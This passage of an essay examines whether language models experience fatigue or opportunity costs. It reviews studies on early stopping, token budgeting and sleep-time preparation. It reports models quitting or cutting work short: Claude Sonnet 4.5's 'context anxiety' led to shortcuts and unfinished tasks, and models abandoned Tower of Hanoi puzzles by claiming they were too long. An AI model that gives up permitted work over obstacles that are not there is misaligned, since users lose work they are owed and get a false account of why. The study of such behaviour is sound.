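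The researchers also didn't test the effect of rest. They could have paused a model halfway through an answer and then let it continue, but the index would have resumed at the same value, because all three signals depend only on the weights and the text.

### A pause that adds work

*Chatsparent* (Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, describes a chat program that shows the index while a model writes and offers ways to lower it. One option, called PAUSE, inserts a one-line check of the model's focus every 30 tokens. Despite its name, this gives the model more text to process, and in the published example the answer took 228 seconds instead of 213.

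Two other options work like compaction without a summary: they put the original prompt back in front of the most recent 128 tokens and drop what came between. A fourth option adjusts how randomly the program picks each word, to keep entropy near a target. Since entropy is part of the index, this could lower the score without improving the answer.

The published results come from one question and one model, Falcon-7B-Instruct. PAUSE and the entropy adjustment both lowered the average index from 0.36 to 0.31, and the other options lowered it to 0.32 and 0.34. Marwah and colleagues don't report whether the answers improved. *Chatsparent* uses a healthy entropy range of 1.5 to 3.0, while the larger study uses 3.8 to 5.0. An entropy of 3.4 would be too high in the first and too low in the second, which makes it hard to treat the index as a measure of one underlying state.

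### From small models to current ones

Marwah and colleagues limited answers to 120 tokens, or roughly 90 English words. More than 40 per cent of what OPT-2.7B wrote repeated earlier phrases. Current models routinely write thousands of words without looping, so the index mostly measures a failure that larger and better-trained models no longer show.

Newer models are also much better at using long texts. On a test that hides eight items in a very long text, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 per cent on texts of up to a million, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5 and 73.8 per cent. If a nearly full context window itself caused fatigue, it would be surprising for better training to remove almost all of the drop in scores.

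However, finding items in a text is easier than working on a problem for hours. The searches that ended early in Xia and colleagues' experiments involved models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to one of the strongest models available in November 2026, still includes advice about "early stopping" and "caution that builds up". Small models are therefore a poor predictor of when or how a current model's work will deteriorate, but the largest models can still behave differently as a task goes on.

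## Can a language model face an opportunity cost?

An opportunity-cost theory might explain why a language model stops early even when it hasn't run out of anything. The theory requires a capacity with rival uses, an estimate of what the current use gives up, and a signal that moves the capacity to another use when that use becomes more valuable. A bakery with one oven can meet all three requirements. Baking a cake means not baking bread, the baker knows roughly what the bread would earn, and the baker switches to bread when it would earn more than the cake. If the baker filled orders in the sequence they arrived, some cakes would still earn less than bread would have, but the difference wouldn't affect what went into the oven.

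A model might also stop early because someone told it to be brief, or because its training made stopping a likely way to continue that kind of text. Researchers can test for sensitivity to opportunity cost by making the alternative more valuable, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the model behaves differently. Showing that the behaviour was learned wouldn't settle the question, since a model would have to learn to estimate opportunity costs too.

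### One token and one answer

A language model produces each token in a single pass through its network, dividing its attention among the parts of the text. The shares depend on which parts help to predict the next token, not on whether some other task would be more valuable. A standard network can't stop at the tenth layer to work on a different conversation, so nothing in a single pass could count as switching tasks.

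In a chat with a single request, the model has more choice about how much to write, because it can write 50 tokens or 5,000. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and if there is a limit on length, long reasoning leaves less room for the answer. Otherwise the extra tokens use up nothing the model could have used elsewhere. When the model finishes, the network does no more work on that conversation until the next message, so the model doesn't move on to something it prefers.

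How long a model reasons often depends on instructions. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) varied how much GPT-4o wrote by telling it to answer in one sentence or to double-check its reasoning. For OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, they changed a built-in setting for reasoning effort.

Developers can also penalize length during training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the scoring deducts 0.05 points for every 1,000 tokens. Another 1,000 tokens are then worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. A model trained this way may learn to stop when more thought is unlikely to help. But the penalty doesn't rise when a better use for the tokens appears, so it is at most a rough average of the value of using them elsewhere.

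### Is there really nothing else to do?

Some tests suggest that language models prefer certain tasks to others, so they may have competing goals. According to *Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5*, by Meditations on Digital Minds, the model preferred only 70.2 per cent of non-harmful tasks to opting out, compared with 90 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4. Sonnet 4.5 therefore ranked the alternative of opting out above about three in ten harmless tasks.

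This is evidence of a preference, but not of an opportunity cost that affects work in progress. As with Peter and chess, the reason may lie in the task rather than the alternatives. For example, a model might opt out because the task description resembles requests it learned to refuse.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers offered models two tasks and asked them to pick one and explain why. The researchers also had a judge rate the effort and quality of models' answers, but when models chose between tasks, the researchers kept only the choice. They therefore didn't test whether an attractive alternative makes a model do worse at its current task.

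Embrey and colleagues varied the alternative in their experiments, which would be easy to adapt for a language model. Researchers could give a model a long series of sums and tell it that either a dull task or an interesting one comes next. Identical copies of the model could do each version, which is impossible with people. Even if the model did worse on the sums before the interesting task, it might only be imitating people, because its training text presumably contains many descriptions of someone rushing through a chore to get to something better.

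### Finishing early

Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at the AI company Cognition saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 begin to summarise its work and make quicker decisions as it approached the limit of its context window. Sometimes it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished even though it had plenty of room left. People who build such systems call this "context anxiety".

Hurrying can make sense when few tokens are left. Suppose a programming agent has 20,000 tokens left and needs 5,000 to save its work and write handover notes. If it spends 16,000 on a new feature, it won't be able to finish the notes. Tokens therefore have competing uses even within one task. But hurrying with 150,000 tokens left achieves nothing, so Sonnet 4.5 may have been responding to a real kind of opportunity cost but estimating it badly.

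Evidence from Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5's developer, makes this less likely. In an account of its work on long programming tasks, the company says that compaction was not enough, and that engineers had to start a new agent with an empty window and handover notes. Compaction frees up room, so an agent that hurried only because room was short should have slowed down again. Perhaps the summaries still contained signs that the job had been going on for a long time.

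When Anthropic's engineers used the same system with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer finished early. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the fresh starts had become "dead weight". Opus 4.5 also had a limited context window, so the limit alone can't explain the early finishing. A better explanation would be a habit that the earlier model learned in training and Opus 4.5 did not.

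*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied early finishing with the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three disks and 4,095 for twelve. At ten tokens a move, writing out the twelve-disk solution would take about 41,000 tokens. Models like the six in the study can typically write 60,000 to 128,000 tokens.

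A panel of language models checked each attempt for statements that the task was too long or exceeded the capacity of the model attempting it. The table shows how often a failed attempt involved giving up for this reason rather than trying and getting the puzzle wrong.

| Model | Share of failures from giving up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
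| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model best known for context anxiety, rarely gave up on these puzzles. Its behaviour in programming sessions may depend on a long history of work that a single puzzle doesn't provide.

Igbinedion and colleagues think models give up because they overestimate how many tokens they need. Models that complained about length overestimated by 24 per cent, while the others underestimated by 19 per cent. But the researchers asked for these estimates after the models had finished, so the estimates can't show what made a model stop. A model that has just written that a puzzle is too long may give a high estimate to be consistent with what it wrote.

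Attempts with such complaints were 15 percentage points less likely to succeed, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. When they did succeed, the answers were 54 per cent longer, whereas we would expect shorter answers from a model that was rationing its tokens.

The researchers then trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on successful solutions that contained no complaints about length. On seven-disk puzzles, which they had left out of the training, the rate of complaints fell from 0.63 to 0.34. With five disks it fell from 0.28 to 0.12, and accuracy rose from 76.7 to 83.3 per cent, a small gain of probably two puzzles out of 30. Training on all the successful solutions, including those with complaints, reduced accuracy to 46.7 per cent. The training changed a habit, since the puzzles and their alternatives stayed the same throughout.

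### Several problems on one budget

An agent with several tasks and a fixed number of tokens faces an opportunity cost whether it responds to it or not. Suppose a model has 6,000 tokens for three exam questions:

| Question | Points | Tokens needed | Points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3,000 | 2.0 |

If the model works through the exam in order, it solves question 1, runs out of tokens and scores 2. If it skips question 1, it scores 11. The opportunity cost of question 1 is therefore 11 points.

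Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models exams like this, with 5, 10 or 20 maths questions. The models could see every question and its points and work in any order. If they were responding to opportunity cost, they should have used more tokens on questions worth more points. But the correlation between points and tokens was zero in the shortest exams and only 0.11 in the longest.

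The order of the questions mattered much more. Models mostly worked from the top down, and in the longest exams the correlation between a question's position and the tokens it received was −0.48. In ten-question exams, they chose the best-value questions no more often than a random selection would have. They used about a third of their tokens on questions they had failed even when allowed up to 40,960 tokens each.

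Telling the models to plan made them spread their tokens more widely. With 20 questions, the share of the exam that five of the models worked on seriously rose from 40 to 54 per cent. But they didn't consider points any more than before, so the instruction changed how they worked without making them weigh the alternatives. Harder questions did receive more tokens, especially in short exams. Fan and colleagues think this happened because models kept going once they had started, rather than deciding in advance that a question deserved more.

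*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Those two came out in spring 2026, and newer models have since overtaken them. Each test had six problems in maths, programming or abstract reasoning, which shared a budget of either 20 or 80 per cent of what the model used when it had no limit. Wang and colleagues also ran each model on every problem separately, then calculated how it could have divided its budget to get the most problems right.

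The calculated division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons. Without tools, the average difference was more than one problem out of six. These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the models' mistakes, because the calculation used results that no model could have known in advance. Opus 4.8 came within 3 to 11 per cent of the calculated best when it could run code and had the larger budget.

The length of the text probably wasn't the main cause. When Wang and colleagues showed two models all six problems but asked for only one answer, accuracy fell by an average of just 1.1 percentage points compared with showing one problem alone.

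With the larger budget and access to tools, GPT-5.5 often abandoned problems after partial progress. This accounted for 55 per cent of the problems that it missed but the calculated division would have included. A person who gave up like that might say they were tired, or that another problem looked more promising. But Wang and colleagues found no case in which GPT-5.5 substantially changed its strategy in response to what it had learned while working, so there is little sign that it was comparing the problems.

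An outside program can do some of the comparing. When Wang and colleagues made three models try every problem briefly before returning to any, all three did better at programming. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 2.60 correct answers to 4.10. The same rule made GLM-5.2 worse at maths, perhaps because a brief attempt at a maths problem reveals less than a failed program test about whether the problem is worth continuing.

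*ROI-Reasoning* (2026) instead trains the model itself, first to predict how much computation each problem will need and then to divide a fixed number of tokens among several problems. A model that learned to do this well would meet all the requirements of the opportunity-cost theory, because it would have limited tokens, an estimate of what each problem was worth relative to the tokens it needed, and a reason to leave one problem for another.

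### Who pays for a busy server?

The chips that run a language model have other uses, and while they generate one person's answer, they have less capacity for everyone else's. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that in a given week, more than 10 per cent of people who use Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, manage at least three agents at once. Those agents compete for the same quotas and servers.

The company that runs the servers bears the opportunity cost. If a long answer delays a hundred paying customers, the company may lose business, but the model writing the answer loses nothing. Similarly, the opportunity cost of a taxi waiting outside a concert hall falls on the driver, who misses other fares, and not on the car.

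The model usually has no information about the queue of requests, so a busy hour doesn't by itself change what it writes. The company can make the model write less when demand is high by lowering the length limit or the reasoning effort. But then the company's software or staff have compared the alternatives, and the model follows an instruction.

Servers are also a poor fit for a theory of fatigue because their opportunity cost rises and falls with demand. Even six hours into a conversation, the opportunity cost of continuing it falls when fewer other customers are using the servers.

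### What would a model gain from rest?

According to the replay model, rest is worthwhile only if it improves later decisions. A language model with fixed weights can gain from stopping to think in the middle of a task, because its written reasoning stays in the context window. But if the system stores nothing between conversations, thinking during a break between them can't improve any later answer, so any delay to useful work is a loss.

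This changes if the system can store what it works out. Lin and colleagues tested such a system by splitting maths problems into background information and a question, which the model sees only later. In one problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing either 1 or 4 counters from a pile. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The question asks how many pile sizes up to 2,024 let Bob force a win. While waiting for the question, a model could work out that Bob can force a win whenever dividing the number of counters by 5 leaves a remainder of 0 or 2. Once the question arrived, it would only have to count the pile sizes that fit this rule, which gives 809.

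The researchers asked models to draw any conclusions from the background that might be useful, and saved the result as text. When the question arrived, the model received this text in place of the original background. The researchers used thousands of school-level problems and 60 from the AIME, a difficult American competition for school students.

With preparation, models reached the same accuracy using about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13 per cent on the school problems and 18 per cent on the competition problems. It helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background. But when GPT-4o and its smaller version could write at length after seeing the question, they did slightly better without preparation, possibly because the prepared text contained irrelevant material. The o1 model gained little from preparation.

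Preparation pays off only if enough questions follow. Lin and colleagues assumed that a token costs ten times as much when a user is waiting as when nobody is, because fast answers require more expensive use of the servers. Suppose that answering from scratch takes 1,000 tokens, preparation takes 20,000, and each answer then takes 200. If an idle-time token costs 1 unit, the totals are:

| Questions about the same background | Cost without preparation | Cost with preparation |
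|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 26,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 40,000 |

With ten questions, preparation reduces the average compute per answer by a factor of 2.5, the same saving that Lin and colleagues report. As with replay, the benefit depends on how often the result will be used.

Companies already sell something similar. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced "dreaming", a process that reviews an agent's past sessions and stored notes, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and rewrites the notes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a customer that uses agents for legal work, but doesn't describe the comparison.

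So rest can be valuable for a system built around a language model, even if the model's weights never change. But these systems don't need anything like fatigue to trigger it. Dreaming runs on a schedule, whether or not the system needs it. Lin and colleagues' models prepared while nobody was waiting for an answer, so they gave up no other work. A rat must stop running to replay a route, but a company can have one copy of a model review the notes while another keeps answering questions. A fatigue signal would be useful only if the same agent had to choose between working and reorganising what it knew.

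### A signal without a feeling

Engineers could build an agent that makes this choice. Before each step, it would compare the value of carrying on with the value of reorganising its notes, and stop work when reorganising them was worth more. It would then have a control signal that served the function Agrawal and colleagues assign to fatigue. The theories differ on whether it would also feel tired.

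Someone who thinks fatigue requires a depleted store can deny that the agent is fatigued, however it behaves, because nothing in it has run down. Those who attribute fatigue to a build-up of by-products would have to decide whether a long, cluttered text counts as a by-product. Neither view explains why a low store or a build-up of by-products should feel like anything, even in a person.

Kurzban and colleagues, quoted in *When do we experience effort?*, call effort "the conscious, experienced measurement of the costs" of continuing. This describes what the measurement is like for people, who are already conscious, and doesn't imply that every system that measures costs is conscious. If every such system were conscious, the software that divides a laptop's processor between programs might feel effort too.

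Agrawal and colleagues go further and identify the feeling of fatigue with a quantity they think the brain calculates. Taken literally, this would mean that their simulated agent was tired in its 54-square maze, because the program calculated that quantity before every move. A more plausible reading is that they are explaining what human tiredness tracks, which leaves open what else a system needs to feel tired.

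Holton and Holton's theory of effort as resistance makes feeling essential, because they doubt that effort exists apart from the experience of it. On their view, an agent that kept working against a signal to stop would be making an effort only if the signal felt like something to it.

A model's statements about its own state can't settle the matter. Igbinedion and colleagues' panel looked for statements about running out of room, which a model can produce without being anxious, just as a calm novelist can write a panicking character. Training roughly halved how often GPT-OSS-20B made such statements on the harder puzzles, but if any anxiety was behind them, the training may not have reduced it.
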